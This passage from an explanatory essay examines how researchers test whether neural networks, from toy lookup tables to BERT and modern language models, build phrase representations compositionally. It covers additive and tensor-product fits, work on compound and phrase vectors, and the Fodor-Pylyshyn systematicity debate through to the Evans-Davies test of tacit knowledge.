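where A and B are weights (single numbers or matrices) and c is a constant vector. Addition is the case in which both weights are one and c is zero. A researcher records the network's vectors for many phrases and for their parts, finds the weights that work best on most of the phrases, and applies them to the rest. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the predicted and actual vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length, so a prediction that is twice as long as it should be can still score 1.

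Affine prediction needs a vector for every part, and the table network has none. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) instead treats the part vectors as unknowns. Its method, tree reconstruction error, starts with a description of how each input divides into parts, a fixed composition function and a measure of distance. Each basic part gets an adjustable vector, and the composition function combines these vectors, from the smallest constituents up, into a prediction for each whole. An optimiser then adjusts all the part vectors together until the predictions are as close as possible to the network's actual vectors. The error is the average distance that remains.

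With addition, the error for the nine sentences is zero. Changing only "Bill sings" in the original four-sentence table from (8, 1) to (8, 5) would raise that table's average error to 1, and no choice of name and predicate vectors could reduce it.

Even if the error is zero, we can't tell which part vectors a network uses, or whether it uses any. We could add (1, 1) to every name vector and subtract it from every predicate vector without changing any sentence vector. "Ann" would become (2, 3) and "sleeps" (−1, 3), which still add up to (1, 6).

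The error can also be low because every whole has nearly the same vector, in which case almost any composition function will predict them. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks on a game in which a speaker network describes two objects with a string of characters and a listener network has to identify them. Speakers whose messages had a lower error tended to lose less performance on new objects (r = 0.50), but their pairs also tended to score worse overall (r = 0.57). One reason is that a speaker that always sends the same message is easy to approximate.

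### Adding words together with their positions

Plain addition ignores order, so it gives "Ann saw Bill" and "Bill saw Ann" the same vector. Tensor-product representations, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, solve this by combining each word (a filler) with its position (a role) before adding. In a simplified example without "saw", "Ann" has the vector (1, 2), "Bill" has (3, 1), the first position has (1, 0) and the last has (0, 1). The tensor product multiplies every entry of the role vector by every entry of the filler vector, so "Ann" in first position gives a grid with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), and "Bill" in last position gives one with rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). Adding the grids and writing the rows one after the other produces (1, 2, 3, 1). Exchanging the names produces (3, 1, 1, 2).

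McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether the vectors of trained networks have this form. Their method learns filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear transformation M that make

M(flatten(Σ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ))

as close as possible to the network's own vector for each sequence. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, and "flatten" means writing the grid as a single list. The researcher has to supply a hypothesis about the roles, such as positions counted from the left.

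McCoy and colleagues first examined recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single hidden state. An encoder turned a sequence of up to six digits into a vector, and a decoder had to reproduce the digits from it. They then replaced the encoder with their fitted sum and left the decoder unchanged. When each digit's role was its position counted from both ends, the decoder reproduced more than 99% of the sequences. The figure was 87% for positions counted from the left, 11% from the right, and zero when all digits had the same role.

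The fitted sum describes the encoder's results with impressive accuracy but is wrong about its process. The encoder reads the digits in turn and applies a nonlinear update after each one, whereas the sum treats all the digits at once, without such updates. The title's phrase "implicitly implement" is therefore accurate for the vectors but not for the steps that produce them.

Which roles fitted depended heavily on the training task. For a network that had to sort the digits, a sum that ignored position reached 89%, since sorting does not require the original order. Similarly, for four networks that encode English sentences, sums without positions approximated the vectors nearly as well as sums with positions or tree structure on most tests. For one of them, InferSent, the scaled error was 0.19 without positions and 0.16 with tree positions. A good additive fit may therefore reflect little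 more than which words are in the sentence.

### Phrases and compounds in language models

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, ran an early large test on transformers. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English text, split each into two parts by its grammar, and recorded the vectors that BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2 produced for the phrase and for each part. They then tried to predict the phrase vector by adding the part vectors, by multiplying each part vector by a single weight and adding a constant vector to their sum (affine prediction), and by using a small neural network. Affine prediction generally worked best on held-out phrases. It could not have succeeded by memorising examples, because two weights and a constant vector are far too few numbers to store 823,000 phrases.

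The raw similarities were very high, partly because these models' vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by also measuring how close each prediction came to the vector of a random phrase.

They then tested whether the fit was related to meaning. Three people rated how far the parts account for the meaning of the whole in 1,001 phrases, a mixture of idioms and ordinary phrases with the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency. The correlations between these ratings and the quality of the predictions ranged from −0.05 to 0.19, depending on the model and the type of vector. When the raters thought one part contributed more to the meaning, the phrase vector was closer to that part only about half the time or less. In RoBERTa, for example, the vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas". So a phrase vector can be easy to predict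 from the vectors of its parts even when the phrase's meaning is hard to predict from the meanings of those parts.

More recent models show a clearer additive pattern. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) compared BERT with three commercial text-embedding models on 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "turtleneck". They predicted each compound's vector by several methods, including addition and ridge regression, a form of affine prediction that discourages large weights. They also measured how much the distribution of similarities between predicted and actual vectors differed from the distribution for random pairs of compounds, with 0 meaning that the two are identical.

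| Model | Similarity, addition | Similarity, ridge regression | Separation from random pairs, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

BERT has the highest similarities but by far the weakest result, because unrelated compounds also have similar vectors in BERT. OpenAI's model has the lowest similarities, but they are still well above those of random pairs.

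Nagar and colleagues also invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", by joining parts of existing ones. In the Mistral model, addition predicted the invented compounds about as well as the real ones (0.862 against 0.854). A network that stored a vector for each familiar compound would have nothing stored for "zoodough", so this is much better evidence against a lookup table than the results for "bookstore". The results do not support Nagar and colleagues' conclusion that compositionality comes from the architecture of these models and not from their training, because training on ordinary compounds could teach a network a general way of handling new ones. To support that conclusion, they would have needed to test untrained versions of the models.

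Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, did include an untrained network. They used 2,458 sentences from conversations with digital assistants, labeled with concepts such as "location" and "genre". The sentences contained 90 combinations of concepts, and they averaged the vectors for each combination. They left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the other 89, and added the relevant concept vectors to predict the missing combination's average vector. As a control, they repeated the procedure after shuffling the labels.

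For SBERT, a transformer that produces sentence vectors, the average similarity was 0.776 with the real labels and 0.487 with shuffled ones. The correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time, compared with 4% after shuffling. For Llama, the similarities were 0.936 with the real labels and 0.815 with shuffled ones. Both models' sentence vectors were averages of the hidden states of all the tokens. Averaging involves adding, so this step could produce some of the additivity regardless of how the network computed the individual hidden states.

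Guo and colleagues then tested versions of BERT saved at different stages of training, using the hidden state of a single special token. Before any training, the similarity was 0.9884 with the real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, so the high score was not evidence of compositional structure. After 20,000 training steps, the figures were 0.879 and 0.772. But the untrained network placed the correct combination among the nearest five 44% of the time, the same rate as after a million steps, compared with about 6% for guessing among 90 combinations. Sentences that mention the same kinds of things often share words, and even random weights preserve some of that overlap.

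The results also depend on how a researcher obtains the part vectors. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether the vectors for fragments of a word add up to roughly the vector for the whole word. For Aya and Gemma 2, they do when the model processes the fragments separately. For Llama, they do only if the model has first processed the fragments together, which may be a sign of more memorisation, according to the study. Vectors obtained that way already contain information about the whole word, so predicting the whole from them is weaker evidence about how the model built it.

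Noun compounds offer a harder test than overall similarity because their meaning includes a relation that neither noun states. A gas lamp is a lamp that uses gas, and rain drops consist of rain. In *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) used 60 compounds for which people had rated 18 possible relations. They trained a linear probe to predict these ratings from hidden states. The input was either the hidden states recorded after the model had processed both nouns in one sentence, or the average of two hidden states recorded with the nouns in separate sentences. Processing the nouns together improved predictions for GPT-2 and a small DeepSeek model but made little difference for Phi-1 and LLaMA-3.2.

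Kendrick and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and DeepSeek actively process the combination, while Phi-1 and LLaMA-3.2 learned during training which relations tend to go with which nouns. The conclusion about Phi-1 and LLaMA-3.2 is a useful warning that separate nouns can predict part of a compound's meaning even if nothing in the network has combined them. The conclusion about GPT-2 and DeepSeek is less secure because the study did not test new compounds. "Gas lamp" is a familiar compound, so GPT-2 could have retrieved information about it as a unit.

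Results were weaker when researchers tested relations in new compounds. *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much the vector changes in BERT and Llama-2-13b when a paraphrase such as "man made of snow" replaces "snowman". The more plausible people found the paraphrase, the less the vector changed. This effect of plausibility was much smaller for new compounds, and older models based on word statistics did better than the transformers. This is compatible with the good result for "zoodough", because addition can put a new compound in roughly the right region without capturing how its parts are related.

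A model may not use information about a phrase even when its hidden states contain it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested whether models draw the right inferences from phrases with adjectives, such as that a new record is a record but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Probes found information about the correct inference in the hidden states of all twelve models, consistently above chance, but the models' answers varied widely. On one test, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.6 and a Qwen model with 14 billion scored 12.6. Dhar and colleagues note that they have not established a causal link between the information in the hidden states and the answers.

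### A lookup table that never adds

Suppose the engineer copies the nine sentence vectors into the table network, which never adds anything and returns (3, 6) for "Cora swims" by reading its ninth row. Addition still predicts this vector exactly from the other eight. Affine prediction is also exact, the tree reconstruction error is zero, and a tensor-product decomposition fits perfectly.

Covering "Cora swims" did not help, because we hid it only from the fitting procedure and the network already had the row. Cross-validation, the standard practice of fitting a function to some phrases and testing it on others, has the same limitation when the network was trained on all the phrases. It guards against a fitted function that merely memorises the data, but the network may still have memorised every phrase.

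A natural reply is that such a regular table is very unlikely to arise by chance, so something must explain it. An obvious explanation would be that the network adds.

This is a good argument that an explanation exists, but the explanation may lie in how the vectors were produced rather than in what happens now. The engineer's table is additive because an adding network produced its rows, although nothing is added when the table is used. Training can also produce additive vectors without an adding network to copy. Word2vec, an older method, learns one stored vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. "Weightily" and "weightiness" have separate rows, and neither is built from "weight" and a suffix when it is retrieved. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that adding vectors for roots and suffixes predicted held-out words better than chance, with an average similarity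 of 0.44. Words with the same root tend to appear in texts on the same subjects, and words with the same suffix tend to occupy the same places in sentences, so training gives their vectors shared directions.

Guo and colleagues found a much closer fit, 0.97, for vectors that a recommendation system had learned for film viewers. They averaged the vectors of 6,040 viewers into 14 groups by age and gender, then predicted each group's vector from the others. The system learned each viewer's vector from film ratings, and tastes happen to vary with age and gender in a roughly additive way, so the close fit isn't evidence that the system builds a viewer's vector by combining age and gender. The averaging also removed most individual differences, which made the task easier.

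Phrases can acquire regular vectors in the same way. Andreas trained vectors for words and two-word phrases from the contexts in which they occurred. Adding the word vectors approximated the phrase vector well for "polo shirt" and "research project" but badly for "nest egg" and "lip service". Across phrases, the error was lower where people judged the meaning to be more compositional (a correlation of −0.34). "Research project" occurs in much the same contexts as "research" and "project", whereas a nest egg has little to do with nests or eggs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* that a related process occurs in transformers. Once a model has learned a grammatical structure, it treats the structure as a new unit and learns the contexts in which that unit appears. Training history could therefore produce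 regular representations of wholes in transformers too. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that regular geometry can even accompany direct processing.

This explanation doesn't cover combinations that were absent from training. Training can put a vector in a row only if the row exists, and a network that handles thousands of invented compounds cannot have a row for each. If the vector for an invented compound such as "zoodough" can be predicted from its parts, that is evidence against a bare lookup table, because some general process must have produced the vector.

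That process could still work from other wholes instead of from parts. *Compound interpretation is based on analogy* (2026) develops such an account of how people understand compounds. It compares CAOSS, an established model that predicts a compound's meaning from the meanings of its constituents, with CAM, a rival that draws analogies with other compounds that share a constituent. Both models predicted the meanings of Chinese compounds better when the compounds had three or four characters, which tend to be more transparent, than when they had two. Some of CAM's success with the longer compounds was close to lookup, because when a familiar compound's constituents occur in no other compound, CAM can only use that compound itself. CAOSS did best on the most regular words.

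In the nine-sentence language, the two approaches would give the same results. Suppose the engineer deletes the row for "Cora swims" and adds a rule that computes a missing sentence by adding two related rows and subtracting a third. Adding "Cora sleeps" to "Ann swims" and subtracting "Ann sleeps" would give (3, 6), which is what the combining network gets by adding "Cora" to "swims". The rule would work for any other missing sentence as long as suitable rows remained. The network's process would then be general and its results perfectly additive, but it would still have no separate vector for "Cora", only the rows for "Cora sleeps" and "Cora sings".

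## What compositional processing requires of the parts

A general rule and perfectly additive results are not enough to make a network's processing compositional. A usable definition needs three separate conditions:

1. Representation: the network has an internal state for each part of the expression.
2. Use: the process that produces the whole representation uses those states.
3. Generality: the same operation produces the whole for many combinations of parts.

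The combining network meets all three requirements. It retrieves (1, 2) for "Ann" and (0, 4) for "sleeps", adds them, and processes all other sentences the same way.

### Networks that fall short

The network that fills in "Cora swims" by adding two sentence vectors and subtracting a third fails the representation condition, because all its stored vectors stand for sentences. It therefore has no representations of parts to use.

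Doing the same arithmetic in a different order changes the intermediate vector. If the network first subtracts "Ann sleeps" from "Cora sleeps", it gets (1, 3), and the two "sings" sentences give the same result. This vector depends only on the names and encodes how Cora differs from Ann, which comes close to a representation of Cora. Adding "Ann swims" then gives (3, 6) as before. The two versions have the same inputs, outputs and stored rows, so a researcher could tell them apart only by examining the intermediate steps.

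A network can also have part representations that play no role in building the whole. Suppose the engineer builds a spelling component into the version that does the addition first. This component retrieves (2, 5) for "Cora" and (1, 1) for "swims" and uses them only to write the words out. A probe would find both vectors. But if a researcher changed (2, 5) to Ann's (1, 2), the network would write "Ann" while the sentence vector stayed at (3, 6). This network meets the representation and generality conditions but fails the use condition.

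A network could fail only the generality condition by retrieving the two word vectors and passing them to 100 dedicated units, one for each sentence. The unit for "Ann sleeps" produces a stored sentence vector only when it receives both (1, 2) and (0, 4). Replacing (1, 2) with (3, 1) before it reaches these units changes the result to the vector for "Bill sleeps", so the network does use its part representations. But destroying one unit removes exactly one sentence, and learning an eleventh name would take ten new units, whereas the combining network would need only one new vector.

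Someone could describe the 100 units as performing a single operation, "find the unit that matches". The generality condition therefore needs a test for what counts as the same operation. A reasonable test is whether the network can handle a new combination of familiar parts without storing anything new for it. Generality also comes in degrees. For example, a network might add vectors for 90 sentences and have dedicated units for 10 idioms.

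The representation condition depends on what counts as a representation. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophical theories have converged on two requirements. A state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and that information must guide what the system does next. These requirements do not explain how a representation can be wrong. If flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain but bees sometimes cause it too, a simple causal theory implies that the state represents "flies or bees" and so is never mistaken. Many theories therefore add that, to represent flies, the state must have the function of tracking them. Either evolution or the training of a network can give a state such a function.

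By this standard, the vectors in the spelling component can be genuine representations, since they guide the spelling. But they contribute nothing to the sentence vector, so the use condition has to require that the parts be used in the process that produces the whole.

### A whole that contains its parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two claims. First, its complex representations have constituents, and the content of the whole depends on the content and arrangement of those constituents. Second, its processes respond to this structure. For example, a classical machine can have one operation that takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and returns P, whether P is a single letter or a long formula.

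They compare two small machines that both infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node labeled "A and B" activates a node labeled "A". The other writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains the expression "A", but the node labeled "A and B" has no such part. Only its label has parts, and the network would run the same way with different labels.

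For Fodor and Pylyshyn, the symbols must correspond to real physical structures, and those structures and their arrangement must cause the system's behaviour. Part of a representation is a constituent only if it represents something in its own right, so spreading a representation over many units does not by itself give it constituents.

The combining network is not classical by this standard, because its vector for "Ann sleeps", (1, 6), contains neither (1, 2) nor (0, 4), even though the network built it from those two vectors. An engineer could also fill the table network's rows with word vectors side by side, so that the row for "Ann sleeps" is (1, 2, 0, 4). Each row would then contain its constituents, and later processes could use them separately, but the network would still retrieve the row ready-made. Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement is about the finished representation and what later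 processes can do with it, while compositional processing is about how the network produces the representation.

Their demand creates a dilemma for anyone who proposes neural networks as a theory of the mind. A network without structured representations cannot explain why people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". A network that has such representations, and processes that respond to their structure, is just a classical system that runs on units and connections. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the challenge, says the second kind of network fails to offer an alternative to the language of thought, the hypothesis that people think in inner sentence-like symbols.

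Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rules out too much. They begin with networks that have one unit per concept, where "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" activate the same units and so cannot be distinguished. They then claim that nothing relevant changes if each concept is a pattern over many units. If that were true, no network could have structured representations, not even one that implements a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a symbol-processing computer. But Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks can implement Turing machines.

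Chalmers is right that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument falls short. They show that a pattern over many units can lack constituents, but they needed to show that it must lack them unless the network implements a classical system. Chalmers also considers a more general reading of their argument, which starts from the premise that only systems with classical constituents can have compositional representations. That reading avoids the problem but assumes the point in dispute.

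### Binding names to roles

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky proposed tensor products as a theory of how networks could represent structure. Much later, McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to the vectors of trained networks.

Let the subject role have the vector (2, 1) and the object role (1, 1), and keep (1, 2) for "Ann" and (3, 1) for "Bill". To bind a name to its role, the network takes their tensor product, which here has two rows. Adding the bindings for "Ann saw Bill", again without the verb, gives:

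| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" as subject | (2, 4) | (1, 2) |
| "Bill" as object | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Sum | (5, 5) | (4, 3) |

The network stores only the sum, as activations of 5, 5, 4 and 3 on four units. For "Bill saw Ann" the activations are 7, 4, 4 and 3.

Each name can be recovered with its role's unbinding vector, which has a dot product of one with that role's vector and zero with every other role's vector. The subject role's unbinding vector is (1, −1). Multiplying the first row by 1 and the second by −1, then adding, gives (5, 5) − (4, 3) = (1, 2), which is "Ann". The object role's unbinding vector is (−1, 2), which gives −(5, 5) + 2 × (4, 3) = (3, 1), or "Bill". Smolensky proved that this always works if each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

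A method that needs less computation uses the role vector itself for unbinding. In the example, this gives 2 × (5, 5) + (4, 3) = (14, 13) for the subject role, which is five times "Ann" plus three times "Bill", so the wrong name intrudes with 60% of the weight of the right one. Role vectors at right angles produce no intrusion, and in large networks even randomly chosen role vectors are close to right angles. With 101 entries per role vector, Smolensky's formula gives an average intrusion of about 8% from each other binding. The expected total intrusion equals the strength of the correct filler at 13 or 14 bindings. Smolensky considers this estimate pessimistic, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Performance still worsens gradually as the structure grows, whereas a system with a separate slot for each item works perfectly until it runs out of slots.

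A network that computes these bindings meets all three conditions for compositional processing. It has vectors for the names, it multiplies them by role vectors to produce the whole, and the same multiplication works for any name in any role. Smolensky hoped this would give networks some of the power of symbols without making them mere implementations of symbolic programs, which he thought would be as brittle as the programs themselves.

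### Constituents that are not there

Neither row of the final sum contains (1, 2) or (3, 1). Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) base their objection on this kind of absence in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first actually occurs whenever the second does. The symbol "A" occurs whenever "A and B" occurs on the tape, but the vector for "Ann" does not occur anywhere when the network holds 5, 5, 4 and 3. Someone could calculate that vector, but the network's processes cannot be sensitive to it, because something that is not present cannot cause anything.

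The philosopher Murat Aydede points out in *Language of Thought* (1997) that Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue for this last step. They seem to find it obvious that a process can respond to structure only if the constituents are explicitly present.

The example above shows that this is not true in general. If we replace the first row of the four numbers for "Ann saw Bill" with three times the second row minus the first, and leave the second row alone, the new first row is 3 × (4, 3) − (5, 5) = (7, 4), and the result is the representation of "Bill saw Ann". The same rule exchanges subject and object for any two names, including names that the network has never bound before. The rule responds to the structure of the sentence, although neither name's vector appears in the calculation.

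Fodor and McLaughlin are right that Smolensky's vectors do not have classical constituents, but this follows from their definition of a classical constituent. They are also right that a vector can be recoverable without causing anything, like the names that a probe could read from the table network. But their objection does not show that Smolensky's network fails the use condition, because the vector for "Ann" affected the result when the network multiplied it by the vector for the subject role, and it need not survive in that result.

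In the same year as Fodor and McLaughlin's first version, Tim van Gelder clarified the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the representation of the whole contains the representations of its parts, as a written formula contains its symbols. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for producing the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from it. Tensor products have functional but not concatenative compositionality. Van Gelder concluded that networks can have compositional representations without being classical.

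Functional compositionality allows structure to be represented without concatenation, but it is weaker than compositional processing. It requires that procedures exist for building and decomposing the whole, but the network need not carry them out. A table of precomputed tensor products would therefore qualify, even though the network that uses it never builds or decomposes anything.

Aydede disagrees with van Gelder about what counts as classical. He argues that concatenation is a detail of implementation. If a network has structured representations and processes that respond to their structure, it satisfies both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's defining claims, so it has a language of thought, however it stores the constituents. Aydede leaves open whether any network has both. On his definition, the second half of the dilemma still holds but is much less damaging, because a network could implement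 a language of thought in a new and interesting way. Van Gelder and Aydede could agree on every step a network performs and still disagree about whether to call it classical.

### From active to passive

Chalmers had already built a test case in 1990 using a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network designed to compress tree structures. The network learns to compress three codes of 13 numbers each into a single vector of 13 numbers, and then to restore the original three. Because the compressed vector is as long as each input, it can serve as an input too, so the network can encode a phrase first and then the sentence that contains it.

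The dataset contained 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael", with five options each for subject, verb and object, and 125 passive sentences such as "Michael is loved by John". The encoder learned to compress all 250 and restore them correctly. Chalmers then trained a second network on 75 pairs of active and passive sentences to convert the 13 numbers for each active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive counterpart. When he tested it on the other 50 active sentences, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. Converting passive sentences to active ones worked equally well.

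The second network therefore did more than memorise the 75 pairs. Chalmers also argues that it does not implement a classical procedure, because a classical system would first extract the words from the sentence, whereas his network transforms the whole vector directly. The design has no decoding stage, but its middle layer of 13 units could have separated the names from each other, and perfect outputs do not rule this out.

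The test sentences were also similar to the training sentences. Training used 75 of the 125 sentences, so each combination of subject and verb appeared about three times on average, with different objects. Vegner and colleagues use a scale of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity means handling new combinations of words when each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity also covers words in positions they never occupied in training, such as "Michael" as a subject when the learner has seen it only as an object. Chalmers's experiment tests the weak kind. In *Connectionism and Systematicity*, Phillips (1994) argued that the feedforward and recurrent networks of the time, as researchers were using them, could not demonstrate the strong kind.

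A more serious limitation is that the perfect score belongs to the second network, which turns one whole into another. The encoder, which builds the wholes, had seen all 250 sentences in training. A later paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, reports that Chalmers found the encoder generalised only to a limited extent when he trained it on a random sample. The paper attributes this to the codes he chose for the words and reports that perfect generalisation is possible on his original material. Chalmers's own results are therefore good evidence that a network can respond to structure without a separate decoding stage, but weaker evidence that his encoder met the generality condition.

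Fodor and McLaughlin had considered a network like this. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they reply that showing how a network could be systematic misses the point. They see systematicity as a law of human thought, and a theory of the mind has to explain why it is necessary. An engineer could wire the same type of network so that it represents "John loves the girl" only if it can also represent something entirely unrelated. Hadley doubts that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if this analysis is correct.

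Chalmers answers that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. On his view, the law concerns how minds develop, so a full explanation would identify the property that makes a network systematic and show that normal development reliably produces it. He admits that connectionists had no account of that development, so the objection still partly applies to networks as an explanation of human thought. It does not apply to the claim that a particular trained network processes phrases compositionally, because that claim is about what the network does, regardless of what else its architecture would have allowed.

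### Current views

Neither side persuaded the other in the 1990s. *On being systematically connectionist* reported no known case of a major supporter of the classical view conceding in print that networks could explain systematicity without being classical. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) was still arguing that Smolensky's solution did not work. Large language models have revived the debate, because they handle new sentences so well that few people now doubt that networks can behave systematically to a considerable degree.

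Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, try to resolve the dispute by separating two levels of explanation, following the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols are useful mainly for describing the problem, and that neural networks provide an increasingly complete account of how minds solve it.

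Their main evidence is that networks now show the behaviour that used to count as evidence for symbols in the mind. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data has. They also point out that people often depart from strict rules, for instance when their beliefs about the world interfere with their judgements of logical validity. Networks acquire these abilities from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code, so symbols still help explain the networks' behaviour.

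The argument undermines the inference from systematic behaviour to symbolic processing in people, but it does not show that networks work without symbols, because a system could behave systematically with or without them. Griffiths and colleagues accept this. They think networks probably fall somewhere between implementing traditional symbol systems and having nothing in common with them, and they say settling the question will require a better theory of when one system implements another.

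They also describe a finding that complicates the generality condition. GPT-2 has a set of components, called a circuit, that predicts "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This circuit stops working after small changes in syntax. Yet similar circuits appear in other tasks and languages, and their components are often highly modular. A network may therefore combine general operations in rather specific ways, so a researcher who asks whether it uses the same operation has to say whether "operation" means a component or the whole circuit.

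The training method can also help networks generalize. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 on many small, randomly generated tasks, each with its own rules for combining words. The model learned to infer the rules of a new task from a few examples. It matched human accuracy and made some of the same mistakes as people. Critics then found that it failed on trivial variations and on more repetitions than it had seen in training. Millière and Buckner think the disagreement depends partly on whether the model is compared with an ideal symbol system, which would never fail in these ways, or with people, who are sometimes unsystematic too.

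According to Vegner and colleagues, behavioural test results concern behavioural systematicity, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerns representational systematicity, a property of a model's internal states. If a model passes a test that really requires systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would predict that it has systematic representations, and a model that passed without them would answer the challenge outright. If a model fails, it may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but fail because a later component does not use them. Behavioural scores cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

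Vegner and colleagues find the evidence about representations in transformers mixed. In one study they cite, a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn extremely well, but the map implicit in its predictions contained impossible roads. The share of valid routes fell sharply when the experimenters forced it to take detours. In another study, Aljaafari and colleagues (2025) found that models do not represent words and phrases as systematic compositions of tokens, and that these representations are spread across attention heads and layers. The spread by itself is weak evidence against compositional processing, because in Smolensky's scheme every unit can help represent every constituent and the process that builds the whole is still compositional.

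Millière and Buckner are more optimistic. They conclude from recent work, including experiments on how language models bind entities to their attributes, that transformers can learn systematic computations on vectors with a hidden compositional structure. They consider it an open question whether this amounts to a classical architecture, and the answer depends partly on the definition of "classical". Fodor and McLaughlin's definition requires showing that the representation of each constituent is present whenever the representation of the whole is, whereas Aydede's requires only showing that the model's processes respond to the structure of its representations. Compositional processing does not depend on this choice, since a network can build wholes from representations of their parts whether or not the finished wholes contain those representations.

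Even a network with a general mechanism may not always rely on it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works the same way whatever the syllogism is about. When the logic conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, information from other parts of the model can override that circuit.

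## The Evans and Davies test for a shared cause

In *Reply*, Gareth Evans (1981) asked what it could mean for ordinary speakers to have tacit knowledge of a theory of meaning that they cannot state. Two systems that assign the same meanings to the same sentences may still differ in how they learn, lose and revise those meanings. Evans used a language of ten names and ten predicates to show how such differences could reveal what underlies a speaker's understanding.

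A theory of this kind consists of axioms from which the meaning of every sentence follows. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate, describes three theories that all fit the 100 sentences:

- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence.
- The 21-axiom theory has one axiom for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule for what it means to put a name before a predicate.
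- The 20-axiom theory has no separate rule. Each predicate's axiom includes it, for example by stating that a name followed by "sleeps" makes a true sentence if the person named sleeps.

Evans proposed that someone who tacitly knows a theory has one disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. If the 21-axiom theory is right about a speaker, a single disposition for "Ann" helps produce the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences about Ann. If the list theory is right, ten unrelated dispositions produce that understanding. Dispositions depend on physical states, presumably in the brain. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that a satisfactory theory therefore has to fit the causal structure of those states.

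Evans did not think these dispositions were beliefs. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from the family, or take small doses to build up resistance. A rat that has learned to avoid the food can only avoid it. Similarly, people can use tacit knowledge only to speak and understand. The blog post concludes that it is not knowledge. That dispute matters little for neural networks, where the useful part of Evans's proposal is the claim about causes.

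### What each theory predicts

Suppose a learner hears the ten sentences about Ann and the ten that contain "sleeps". "Ann sleeps" is in both groups, so there are 19 sentences in total, and together they contain every name and every predicate. A learner who works out what each word contributes can understand the other 81 sentences without further help, while one who stores a list still has to learn each of them separately.

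Losses should also differ. Someone who loses the axiom for "Ann" should lose ten sentences at once, or 19 if they also lose the axiom for "sleeps", whereas each axiom lost from the list should remove only one sentence.

Revision can also distinguish the 20-axiom theory from the 21-axiom theory, which Martin Davies added to the argument in 1987. Suppose that putting a name before a predicate came to describe the past, so that "Ann sleeps" meant that Ann slept. A speaker could adapt under the 21-axiom theory by revising the rule for combining names with predicates, but under the 20-axiom theory would have to revise all ten predicates, and might revise some before others.

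| | 100 axioms | 20 axioms | 21 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences still to learn after the first 19 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences lost with one axiom | 1 | 10 | 10, or 100 for the rule |
| Axioms to revise if "Ann" changes its meaning | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Axioms to revise if all sentences come to describe the past | 100 | 10 | 1 |

These patterns can be strong evidence. If a speaker with a list lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a word would be about one in 866 billion. A patient's loss of exactly the ten sentences about Ann would therefore rule out a list whose entries fail independently, but not one whose entries might fail together.

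### A list that fails in the right pattern

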